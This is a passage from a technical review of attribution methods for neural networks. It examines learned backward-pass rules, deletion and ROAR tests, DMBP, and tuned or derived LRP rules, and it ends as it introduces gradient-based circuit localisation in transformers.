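| 3 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 301,056 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 13,547,520 | 4,224 |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so there are 90 trainable parameters for each number in the attribution map. Yang and colleagues place modules at nonlinearities between two convolutions. If this placement excludes the last convolutional layer, the number of parameters falls by less than 1%.

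In principle, the first layer's multipliers are enough to produce any map. Each of the layer's 64 filters covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which is 27 numbers. If the filters span all 27 dimensions, some weighted sum of them is zero everywhere except at one colour value of the centre pixel. As long as the signals from the layer above aren't zero, the multipliers can form such a sum at every position and give any pixel any score. The tanh limits the size of the scores, but the scaling step makes their size irrelevant. The only real limit is the final multiplication by the input, which makes the attribution zero wherever the input value is zero.

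The map would keep some of the network's structure if the optimiser stayed near its starting point. In practice, the optimiser takes few steps, but they are large enough that it could still move far from that point. Yang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.2, and Adam's early steps change each parameter by roughly the learning rate. Eight steps could therefore move a parameter by about 1.6, enough to turn a multiplier of 1 negative.

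The per-channel design has about one parameter for every 36 values in the image, so it can't produce an arbitrary map. Yang and colleagues report that it still led to a significant improvement. Good scores from this design would be stronger evidence for learned rules than the same scores from the per-position version, because most of the map has to come from the backward pass.

### Results

For the deletion tests, Yang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random images and hid at most 5% of each image.

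| Dataset | Networks | MoRF, highest scores first | LeRF, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | A network with two convolutional layers | All methods similar | All methods similar |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A network with four convolutional layers; VGG-16 | Learned rule best | Learned rule best |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception v3 | Learned rule best by a large margin | Only the learned rule's deletions raised the score |

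Yang and colleagues compared their method with others including gradient times input, DeepLIFT, LRP-epsilon, integrated gradients and both of Fong and Vedaldi's kinds of trained mask. They mention five datasets in the preprint's abstract but report experiments on only these three, and their conference abstract gives the number only as "several".

They also ran ROAR, which retrains a network after removing the top-ranked pixels from every image. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the network with four convolutional layers, which reached 80.73% on intact images. Squared SmoothGrad averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image.

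| Pixels removed | Random ranking | Squared SmoothGrad | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73.65% | 74.90% | 71.83% |
| 50% | 72.46% | 72.97% | 69.81% |
| 60% | 70.89% | 70.79% | 67.32% |
| 70% | 68.98% | 68.33% | 63.80% |
| 80% | 65.85% | 65.19% | 59.08% |
| 90% | 59.58% | 57.47% | 50.72% |

The advantage over a random ranking grows from about 2 percentage points to 9. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the training never involved a retrained network and ROAR's known weakness would make the method look worse. If the pattern of removed pixels revealed the class, the retrained network's accuracy would go up. But the experiment covers only one dataset, one small network and one competitor apart from random removal, and that competitor did worse than random at 40% and 50%. The paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much the 2-point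 difference means.

### Settings and ablations

Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on ImageNet with VGG-16 and measured the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on the area |
|---|---|---|
| Number of optimisation steps | 1 to 60 | 0.86 after 1 step, 0.29 after 8, 0.23 after 60 |
| Threshold for the top mask | 0.55 to 0.95 | From 0.47 down to 0.18 at 0.86 and 0.90, then 0.21 |
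| Steepness of the masks | 1 to 60 | From 0.40 down to 0.13 at 21, then up to 0.22 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.5 | From 0.40 down to 0.20, then 0.21 |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 0.1 to 1 | Always between 0.21 and 0.23 |

The drop from 0.86 to 0.29 within eight steps shows how much of the score comes from fitting the individual image. Varying $\lambda$ tenfold made almost no difference, perhaps because the scaling and the fixed threshold already limit how many pixels the masks hide. The defaults for the threshold and the steepness, 0.75 and 10, were not the best values in the table, so Yang and colleagues don't appear to have tuned them to this test.

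In two ablations, the sign-aware loss greatly improved the LeRF curve but slightly worsened the MoRF curve, while the DeepLIFT-style reference made little difference. Yang and colleagues concluded that the module is flexible enough without the reference.

They also tried an ordinary convolution as the module and got no meaningful map. They partly attribute this to the convolution changing the gradients so much that the map is "unrelated to the model". A convolution mixes channels and neighbouring positions, whereas the two working designs only rescale each signal in place. The paper gives no loss or deletion score for this attempt, so the optimiser may have failed, or it may have found a map with a low loss that looked wrong. In the second case, a low loss would not have been enough to ensure that the map reflected the model.

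The per-position design has enough freedom to produce almost any map, so the same worry applies even when its maps look sensible. Yang and colleagues' remark shows they recognised the danger for the convolution, but they didn't investigate it for the rescaling modules.

### The deletion test resembles the training loss

MoRF hides the highest-scoring pixels and records the class score, and minimising $L^{\text{top}}$ lowers that score after nearly the same operation. LeRF corresponds to $L^{\text{bottom}}$ in the same way, which is why the sign-aware loss helped LeRF so much. Yang and colleagues' method therefore optimises something close to the test metric for each test image, while DeepLIFT, LRP and integrated gradients never measure the effect of deleting pixels.

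Fong and Vedaldi's trained masks do measure it, but they have to be smooth, and the 2019 version also fixes their area. Masks gain nothing from those constraints on a test that hides scattered pixels up to 5% of the image. Yang and colleagues offer Gaussian smoothing as another way to generate masks, but their standard loss has no smoothness term and no random shifts, so the learned rule can find scattered pixels whose removal disrupts the network's prediction.

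The case studies don't show which of these is happening. They cover six images that a network got wrong, with predictions such as "train", "chair" and "horse". The maps didn't match what a person would point to, yet using them to mask the images sharply lowered the wrong prediction. The network may have relied on evidence that people overlook, but an optimiser that had found a few fragile pixels would produce the same result.

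A deletion score can also be good when the network has reached its output in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises this problem for deletion and for the insertion test, which adds pixels back, and examines it by optimising the insertion curve directly and then looking at the hidden layers. In the small network, reducing the input from $(2,1)$ to $(1,1)$ keeps the output at 2, so the removed part of $x_1$ looks irrelevant. But $h_2$ has fallen from 3 to 2, and $h_1$, which had been subtracting from the output, has switched off, going from 1 to 0.

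The main text cites Adebayo and colleagues but reports no parameter randomisation test. Its closest substitute is a test on a single composite picture of a rhinoceros beetle and a Land Rover, in which the map moved to whichever object Yang and colleagues chose. A freely trained mask should also respond to the chosen class, because the loss contains that class's score.

For the same reason, passing the randomisation test would be weaker evidence here than for a handwritten rule. Replacing the trained weights changes the class scores in the loss, which would change the map even if the backward pass contributed nothing. A more useful control would keep the trained network in the loss and randomise only the weights in the backward pass. If the deletion scores stayed the same, the learned rule would just be a complicated way to train a mask. Another useful comparison would be to train an unrestricted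 mask on the same loss, because any advantage of the learned rule would then have to come from the backward pass.

### A derivative function shared across inputs

Yang and colleagues learn a table of numbers for one image. A different approach would be to learn a function that computes each multiplier from what the unit receives, and to use the same function for all images:

$$s'=d_\theta(z)\,s,$$

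where $z$ is the unit's weighted sum and $\theta$ contains a few parameters fitted to many inputs at once. Handwritten rules already have this form. The plain gradient uses $d(z)=f'(z)$. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses

$$d(z)=\frac{f(z)}{z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z)},\qquad \varepsilon=10^{-6},$$

at the activation functions of a language model, with $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ set to 1. A learned version would keep the form and fit the shape of $d$.

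Sharing makes it possible for the fit to fail. Take the small network at two inputs, $(2,1)$ and $(6,3)$, and aim for the effects of zeroing each input, which are $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$. Multipliers fitted to one image at a time match both targets exactly, with 0.75 at $h_1$ and 1.25 at $h_2$ each time. A shared function can't do this:

| Input | Sum at $h_1$ and multiplier needed | Sum at $h_2$ and multiplier needed |
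|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | $d(1)=0.75$ | $d(3)=1.25$ |
| $(6,3)$ | $d(3)=0.75$ | $d(9)=1.25$ |

The value of $d(3)$ would have to be 1.25 for one input and 0.75 for the other. The least-squares compromise is $d(3)=0.8$, which gives attributions of $(0.64,1.28)$ and $(2.88,6.24)$. Some error remains because no rule depending only on $z$ reproduces the deletion effects for this network. One could also fit the function on some images and measure the error on others. This check makes no sense for multipliers trained on the test image itself.

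The example also shows the drawback of sharing. Multiplying the whole input by three multiplies the output by three, so a reasonable rule should also multiply its attributions by three. A function of $z$ can do this here only if it is constant for positive values, but then $m_1=m_2$ and the attributions are always proportional to gradient times input. To do better, the function needs more information, such as the separate positive and negative parts of $z$ that RevealCancel uses.

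If the function also receives the backward signal $s$, it can learn to pass a signal only when $z$ and $s$ are both positive. This is guided backpropagation, a shared rule whose heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers, even though none of its parameters are fitted to an image. Sharing a rule across images therefore prevents it from memorising one map per image but doesn't guarantee that it uses the whole network.

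### Successors

There seem to be few direct successors. The clearest is *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021). Its method, DMBP, also trains a number for every filter at every position, separately for each image, but it doesn't delete any pixels. It is designed to split the network's calculation into a part that supports the class and a part that counts against it.

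For a given image, a ReLU network without bias terms is a product of matrices applied to the input. DMBP multiplies each filter's row in these matrices by a value $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 and runs one backward pass. It then runs another with $1-\sigma$. The passes account for amounts $y^+$ and $y^-$ of the output $y$, and the remainder is $y^\sim=y-y^+-y^-$, which comes from paths that mix the two groups of filters. The training minimises

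$$y^--y^++|y^\sim| .$$

This objective decomposes the output by making one part as positive and the other as negative as possible, while its last term pushes the two parts to add up to the output. The attribution map is the sum of the two parts, without the remainder.

In the small network, the best values are $\sigma=0$ for $h_1$ and $\sigma=1$ for $h_2$. The supporting part is $(2,1)$ and the opposing part is $(-2,1)$, which sum to $(0,2)$. This is again gradient times input, but the split shows that $x_1$ gets zero because it adds 2 to the output through $h_2$ and subtracts 2 through $h_1$. With one hidden layer, no path mixes the two groups, so the total map is gradient times input whatever the values of $\sigma$. In deeper networks, the remainder contains real paths, and dropping them changes the map. The loss depends only on the total of these paths, so large contributions of opposite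 sign can cancel without affecting it.

DMBP has as many parameters as Yang and colleagues' per-position design but is more constrained, because it keeps the ReLU's gate and can't reverse a signal. It is also slower, taking about 20 seconds for 200 steps on an Nvidia 2080 Ti.

Ruiz and colleagues also tested Yang and colleagues' method, using the insertion metric. Insertion starts from a blurred image, restores pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the probability of the labelled class along the way. A higher average is better. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map taken from the last convolutional layer.

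| Method | PASCAL, VGG-16 | PASCAL, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| DMBP | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

In Ruiz and colleagues' tests, Yang and colleagues' rule always beat gradient times input but lost to SmoothGrad, which it had beaten by a large margin in Yang and colleagues' own deletion test on ImageNet. This would be expected if the training had fitted one particular way of removing pixels. The evidence is only moderate, because Ruiz and colleagues had no public code and had to write their own version from a paper that is unclear about the module. They also explained the labelled class rather than the network's top prediction.

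DMBP's own results are less circular because its loss involves no masked images, but the choice of loss still affected which test it did well on. When Ruiz and colleagues trained only the supporting part, the insertion score for VGG-16 on PASCAL rose from 0.57 to 0.62. But the score fell from 0.16 to 0.06 on a companion test, which restores the lowest-scoring pixels first to check whether they show the other labelled objects.

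The paper includes a randomisation test that replaces only the last layer's weights. The rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and between −0.03 and 0.02 for DMBP. DMBP's map clearly changes, but some change was to be expected whatever the quality of the explanation, because the optimisation starts again on the altered network with a new output to split.

A related method uses optimisation without training any parameters. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) considers every flow of relevance through the network that conserves relevance at each unit, and selects the one closest to a reference flow, measured by relative entropy. Bach and colleagues had described LRP as a set of constraints without an objective, and this formulation supplies one. For a given reference the solution is unique, so the optimisation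 can't fit whichever map scores best on a deletion test. But the designer still has to choose the reference, and different references give different propagation rules.

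## 2022 to 2026: searching for the settings of LRP rules

Researchers who tune LRP keep its formulas and optimise only which rule each layer uses and the value of that rule's setting. With one value per layer, VGG-16 needs 16 values, and the same 16 values apply to every image. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, fitted millions of multipliers to each image.

The small network shows how much this narrows the choice. Suppose both layers use the alpha-beta rule with the same $\beta$. The papers on tuning use the opposite sign for $\beta$ from the earlier table of rules, so $\alpha-\beta=1$ and $\beta$ is never negative. If a unit has no negative contributions, all of its relevance goes to the positive ones.

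| $\beta$ | Scores at $x=(2,1)$ | Same answer as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1.33,\ 0.67)$ | Positive-only LRP |
| 0.5 | $(0.5,\ 1.5)$ | RevealCancel |
| 0.67 | $(0,\ 2)$ | Gradient times input |
| 1 | $(-1.33,\ 3.33)$ | None |
| 4 | $(-33.3,\ 35.3)$ | None |

Every row sums to 2, and no value of $\beta$ gives $(2,0)$, although free multipliers could. The settings also carry over to new inputs. Tripling the input triples every contribution, so the shares stay the same and the scores triple. A shared function of $z$ could not do this. But the last row shows that the search can still produce absurd answers, so the outcome still depends on the score used to guide it.

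### Rewriting the network first

LRP divides relevance one layer at a time, so its attributions depend on how a network splits its calculation into layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) repeats an earlier counterexample in which LRP gives different attributions to two networks that compute the same function but arrange their ReLUs differently. The plain gradient depends only on the function, so it is the same for both networks.

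Batch normalisation is a common cause. At test time it is a fixed linear operation that shifts and rescales each channel using statistics gathered during training. For example, a layer might compute $u=x_1-2x_2$, followed by a normalisation that multiplies by $-1$. At $x=(1,2)$, $u$ is $-3$ and the output is 3. Positive-only LRP sends all the relevance to $u$ and then to $x_1$, which makes the only positive contribution to $u$. Merging the two steps gives $2x_2-x_1$, and the same rule then sends all the relevance to $x_2$. Only the second result makes sense, since $x_1$ lowered the output.

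Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, therefore rewrote each network before explaining it. This step, *canonization*, merges each normalisation into a neighbouring linear layer without changing the network's function. For a layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, followed by a normalisation with mean $\mu$, variance $v$, scale $s$ and shift $t$, the merged layer has

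$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,(b-\mu)+t .$$

DenseNets need an extra step because a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next linear layer. Pahde and colleagues swap the ReLU and the normalisation by replacing the ReLU with one whose threshold is the value that the normalisation maps to zero. The normalisation then sits next to the linear layer and can merge with it. This removes only some of the dependence on network structure, because networks that arrange their ReLUs differently can still get different attributions.

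They tested the effect on four ImageNet classifiers, using 50 randomly chosen classes. Faithfulness, measured by a deletion test that blurs regions of the image, improved most on DenseNet-121, rising from 0.15 to 0.31 for Excitation Backprop and from about 0.25 to 0.33 for two mixtures of LRP rules. It changed by at most 0.03 on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for one mixture.

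The scores for VGG-16 after canonization show why the choice of score matters. Both mixtures use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers. Localisation is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside a box around the object, and sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The last column compares the heatmap with one for another class chosen at random, and a value of 1 means no difference.

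| Rule | Sparseness | Faithfulness | Localisation | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Similarity across classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop (positive-only everywhere) | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Positive-only in convolutional layers, epsilon above | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| $\alpha=2,\ \beta=1$ in convolutional layers, epsilon above | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

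Excitation Backprop's heatmap is practically the same for every class, as expected from Sixt and colleagues' convergence result, but it ties for the best localisation and has the best sensitivity. The first two rows differ only in the fully connected layers, and only the last column separates them clearly. A search that left out that column could easily select the rule that gives nearly the same heatmap for every class.

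### A grid of 2,592 configurations

Pahde and colleagues searched over settings of the gamma rule on VGG-13. They divided the layers into four groups (early, middle and late convolutions, and the fully connected layers) and tried $\gamma=0$, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 for each group. They ran all $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations with and without canonization.

They then plotted each score against the $\gamma$ of one group, averaged over all settings of the other groups. Sensitivity depended almost entirely on the $\gamma$ of the early convolutions. Similarity across classes depended mostly on the $\gamma$ of the fully connected layers, which fits the comparison in the table. Canonization changed which $\gamma$ in the early layers gave the best faithfulness.

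The best combination differed from score to score, though the best settings for faithfulness, localisation and sparseness all had a high $\gamma$ in the early layers. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to less noise in the heatmaps. They aimed to show that settings matter, and left better search methods, including evolutionary algorithms, to future work.

### EVO-LRP

Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, took up the evolutionary option. They used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only a score for each candidate and no derivatives. Here a candidate is a list of 16 values, one per trainable layer of VGG-16, with the same rule in every layer. The search runs as follows:

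1. Draw 100 candidates from a multivariate normal distribution.
2. Compute heatmaps for a batch of 64 random ImageNet images with each candidate, and score them.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, and widen it along the directions in which they did well.
4. Repeat, for at most 300 rounds.

A full run tries up to 30,000 configurations. For the alpha-beta rule, $\alpha$ is at least 1 and $\beta=\alpha-1$. For the epsilon rule, $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also let the rule itself vary between layers, but this larger search took a lot of computation and didn't consistently give better results.

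They optimised three scores, which they define as

$$\text{faithfulness}=\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(f(x_{\setminus S}),\,R_S\big)\big|,\qquad \text{sparseness}=\frac{\sum_i|R_i|}{\|R\|_2},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\mathbb E_\delta\,\|R(x+\delta)-R(x)\|_2 .$$

Here $S$ is a set of features, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with those features masked, $R_S$ is the relevance assigned to the set, and $\delta$ is small random noise. The table gives means over the ImageNet validation images. LIME, one of the methods compared, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

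| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| Tuned alpha-beta rule | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Tuned epsilon rule | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule beats LRP-0 on all three scores, and its faithfulness varies much less between images than LIME's (a standard deviation of 0.11 against 2.07). But the comparison with LRP-0 changes both the rule and its settings. The table has no alpha-beta rule with ordinary settings such as $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=2$, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.086 to 1.46 came from the search.

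The tuned epsilon rule's faithfulness score of 0.058 is oddly low. The epsilon rule turns into LRP-0 as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the search allowed very small values of $\varepsilon$, so a successful search for faithfulness should have reached about 0.086. Either the search missed this simple solution, or the settings it found suited the 64 tuning images better than the rest.

### What the three scores reward

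A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so its absolute value can't be 1.46 or, for LIME, 2.24. The reported quantity must differ from the published formula in a way Zhang and colleagues don't explain. The ranking of methods may still be meaningful, but the size of the gaps between them can't be interpreted.

The small network also shows a problem with the formula itself. Hiding $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers the output by 1, 2 and 2 respectively. The next table shows the correlation between these drops and the attributions of the hidden inputs. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the masked output instead of the drop, but this only reverses the sign of the correlation, which the absolute value removes.

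| Attributions | Totals for $x_1$, $x_2$ and both | Absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 2)$ | 0, 2, 2 | 1 |
| $(0,\ -2)$ | 0, −2, −2 | 1 |
| $(0.5,\ 1.5)$ | 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 0.94 |
| $(1,\ 2)$ | 1, 2, 3 | 0.87 |
| $(-33.3,\ 35.3)$ | −33.3, 35.3, 2 | 0.87 |
| $(2,\ 0)$ | 2, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
| $(1.33,\ 0.67)$ | 1.33, 0.67, 2 | 0 |

A map and its negative get the same score, so a heatmap that presents the decisive evidence as counting against the class can get a perfect score. Completeness rules out $(0,-2)$ for an LRP rule here, but it still allows $(2,0)$, which scores higher than positive-only LRP even though its correlation with the drops is −0.5 and that of positive-only LRP is 0. The absurd answer from $\beta=4$ scores as well as $(1,2)$, which gives the exact effect of removing each input.

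The sparseness formula doesn't match the reported numbers either. Zhang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but the ratio is never below 1 and is largest when the relevance is spread evenly. Their code probably computes the Gini index, the measure of inequality that Pahde and colleagues used. Either way, the score depends only on the heatmap. Cubing every attribution, for example, turns $(1,2)$ into $(1,8)$, which is sparser but ranks the inputs identically and adds no information about the network.

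Sensitivity can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score of zero. Under the formula as written, making all the attributions smaller also improves the score. In practice, Excitation Backprop on VGG-16 gives stable heatmaps that hardly depend on the class. The range of the alpha-beta search covers that rule, at $\alpha=1$, but Zhang and colleagues don't list the values of $\alpha$ it selected.

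When they optimised sparseness, the heatmaps traced the outlines of objects. They compare this to early visual processing in the brain and suggest that the model may recognise objects by their contours. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with edge detectors suggests a simpler explanation, that tracing outlines is an easy way to make a heatmap sparse, whatever the model does.

Zhang and colleagues present evidence that their heatmaps respond to the class. In a photograph of bread and wine, the map for "wine bottle" highlighted the bottle and the one for "french loaf" the loaf. But they first subtracted the average map over all classes, which makes small differences visible. In the earlier example of three positive matrices, the two classes had nearly identical maps, $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. Subtracting their average leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which are exact opposites. The subtracted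 maps can therefore be informative without showing that the original maps were.

### New images and new scores

Overfitting to particular images is less of a risk here than with Yang and colleagues' rule. Sixteen numbers are too few to encode 64 heatmaps, and the validation set has 50,000 images. The tuned alpha-beta rule's results vary little across those images, which suggests that its settings generalise, at least for this network.

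However, testing on new images can't establish whether the score was worth optimising, because a rule tuned to produce sparse heatmaps will produce them for new images too. Establishing this requires a score that the search didn't use. For example, one could tune a rule on faithfulness correlation, then run a deletion test with a different replacement value, compare heatmaps across classes and run Sixt and colleagues' cosine test.

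Zhang and colleagues come close to this in a second experiment, where they optimised two scores at a time. Each paired search reached almost the same values as the separate searches. For example, one reached 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.273 for sensitivity, so these two scores don't conflict much under the alpha-beta rule. But for every pair, the table leaves out the third score, which the search hadn't optimised.

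### When a setting is too extreme

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study how the settings affect the scores numerically. They ran deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny. Faithfulness got worse when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low.

Their theory helps explain the result for $\beta$. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, the positive scores $t$ layers below it sum to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$. With $\beta=0$, no score can exceed 1. With a larger $\beta$, positive and negative scores can grow at every layer while still cancelling in the total, as they did in the small network at $\beta=4$.

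The bound doesn't contain the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with them. In the 2025 preprint, Binder and colleagues count this as robustness and say it explains why LRP responds so little to the parameter randomisation test. Both claims can be true, which is another reason not to treat stability as evidence of faithfulness.

A low $\gamma$ fails for a different reason: the gamma rule's denominator can be zero. For example, if a unit receives contributions of $+1$ and $-10$, the denominator is $1-10+\gamma$, which is zero at $\gamma=9$.

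| $\gamma$ | Share of the positive input | Share of the negative input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | −10 |
| 100 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

A ReLU would switch such a unit off, but many layers in transformers have no ReLU after them. Binder and colleagues' bound for the gamma rule requires the negative contributions to total less than $\sqrt\gamma$ times the positive ones, which here means $\gamma>100$. In one of their examples, which explains SwinV2-Tiny's output for a picture of a tricycle, $\gamma=10$ was too low and $\gamma=1{,}000$ was appropriate, which fits this bound. Pahde and colleagues' grid, made for a ReLU network, had no values above 10.

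The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* also tests an automatically tuned version called "lifted" gamma. Based on the inequality, a program could tune $\gamma$ by measuring the positive and negative contributions in each layer and raising $\gamma$ until the condition holds. This would set $\gamma$ on numerical grounds, without scoring any heatmap.

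To measure stability, Binder and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of 25 noisy copies of an image, did the same for another 25 copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. The table shows the median distance for the gradient divided by that for the gamma rule at $\gamma=100$, so values above 1 favour the gamma rule. For the last two columns, the average heatmaps were scaled to the same length before the distance was measured.

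| Network | Plain gamma | Lifted gamma | Plain gamma, scaled | Lifted gamma, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 334 | 434 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 642 | 20,413 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Automatic tuning helped on every network, and helped most on the two that don't use ReLUs. But most of the large advantage over the gradient comes from the gamma rule's smaller values and disappears after scaling. An optimiser working on an unscaled sensitivity score could likewise improve the score by making the values smaller. For plain gamma on EfficientNetV2-S, the preprint gives 1,490 and the later version gives 0.2, so these figures probably also depend heavily on implementation details.

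### Rules derived from a game

Two other papers from 2026 each start from a mathematical problem and show that familiar rules solve it. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops, for a payoff of zero, or continues to a random unit in the layer below, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. A ReLU corresponds to a player who stops when continuing would lose.

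In the small network, play reaches $h_1$ or $h_2$ with equal probability, and the opponent has the turn at $h_1$. Both players continue, because both units have positive sums. Each of the four paths to the inputs has probability 1/4. The game multiplies each path by the total weight size at every step, which is 2 both times, so each path counts as 1. The two paths to $x_1$ cancel because the first player holds the turn on one and the opponent on the other, while the first player holds the turn on both paths to $x_2$. The result is $(0,2)$, which is the derivative. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the game gives the derivative for ReLU networks in general.

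A second version of the game gives the alpha-beta rule. Now the players choose where to go, and they earn the logarithm of a unit's contribution plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best strategy is to choose unit $i$ with probability

$$\pi_i\propto z_i^{1/\tau},$$

where $z_i$ is the size of its contribution. At $\tau=1$, the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, as in the alpha-beta rule. For the contributions 2 and 1 to $h_2$, they are 67% and 33%. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 gives 80% and 20%, a more concentrated heatmap. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ becomes an option to leave the game. The theory therefore gives each setting a meaning, but it doesn't choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\tau$.

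Zimmermann and colleagues' last step was still to search such settings for a good localisation score. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the version of the alpha-beta rule they selected localised better than all the methods they compared it with. *Playing the Network Backward* also compares the distributions of paths before and after randomising a network's weights. The distributions can differ clearly even when the heatmaps look alike, so the backward calculation can depend on the weights in ways that are not visible in the heatmap.

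### Rules derived from optimal transport

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri use relative entropy to measure how close a flow of relevance is to its reference. Relative entropy is zero only when the two are equal. For positive-only LRP, the reference at each unit is each positive contribution's share of their total, such as 2/3 and 1/3 at $h_2$. Relevance can follow these shares exactly and still be conserved, so the minimum is zero and the solution equals the reference.

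When Gibaru and Nyiri compare the amounts flowing along each connection instead of the shares at each unit, the closest flow generally differs from the reference, and finding it requires an iterative algorithm. They call this new rule Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation.

They also propose setting $\alpha$ for each unit, without a search, to the unit's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. The negative contributions get the remaining share. In the small network, this again gives $(1.33,0.67)$, because the only units that receive relevance are the most active in their layers. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, this version had the highest faithfulness of the rules they tested. On VGG-16, all the rules conserved the output up to rounding error but differed in faithfulness, localisation and dependence on the class.

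A derived rule is fixed before anyone scores a heatmap, so it can't overfit the tuning images or exploit a badly defined score. EVO-LRP's settings, by contrast, are only as good as the three scores used to choose them. But a derivation doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Positive-only LRP exactly solves both the game and the transport problem, yet its heatmaps on VGG-16 hardly depend on the class.

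## 2024 to 2026: hand-made rules and learned masks in language models

Most of the networks discussed so far were image classifiers built from linear layers and ReLUs. Language models are transformers, which also normalise their activations, multiply them together and pass them through a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A plain gradient can mislead at each of these operations. From 2024, some researchers wrote new propagation rules for these operations by hand, and others trained masks on the model's internal components.

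### Scoring components with paired prompts

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Attention heads copy information between positions, and small fully connected networks (MLP blocks) process each position separately. Each head and block adds its output for a position to that position's vector. The model then uses the last vector to compute a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

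To find out which components produce an answer, researchers compare two prompts. The first might be "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". The second swaps the names, so its answer is "Tom". Researchers try to explain the logit difference, which is the logit of "Anna" minus that of "Tom". *Activation patching* runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value on the second, and records the change in the logit difference. This measures the effect directly but takes one run per component.

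*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient. It is gradient times input with the paired prompt as the baseline, and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates can be very poor. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching.

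### Where the plain gradient goes wrong

An attention head gives each position a score, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and adds up the positions' values in proportion to the weights. Let $s_j$ be the weight of position $j$, $a_j$ its score, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output with respect to $s_j$. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative with respect to the score as

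$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

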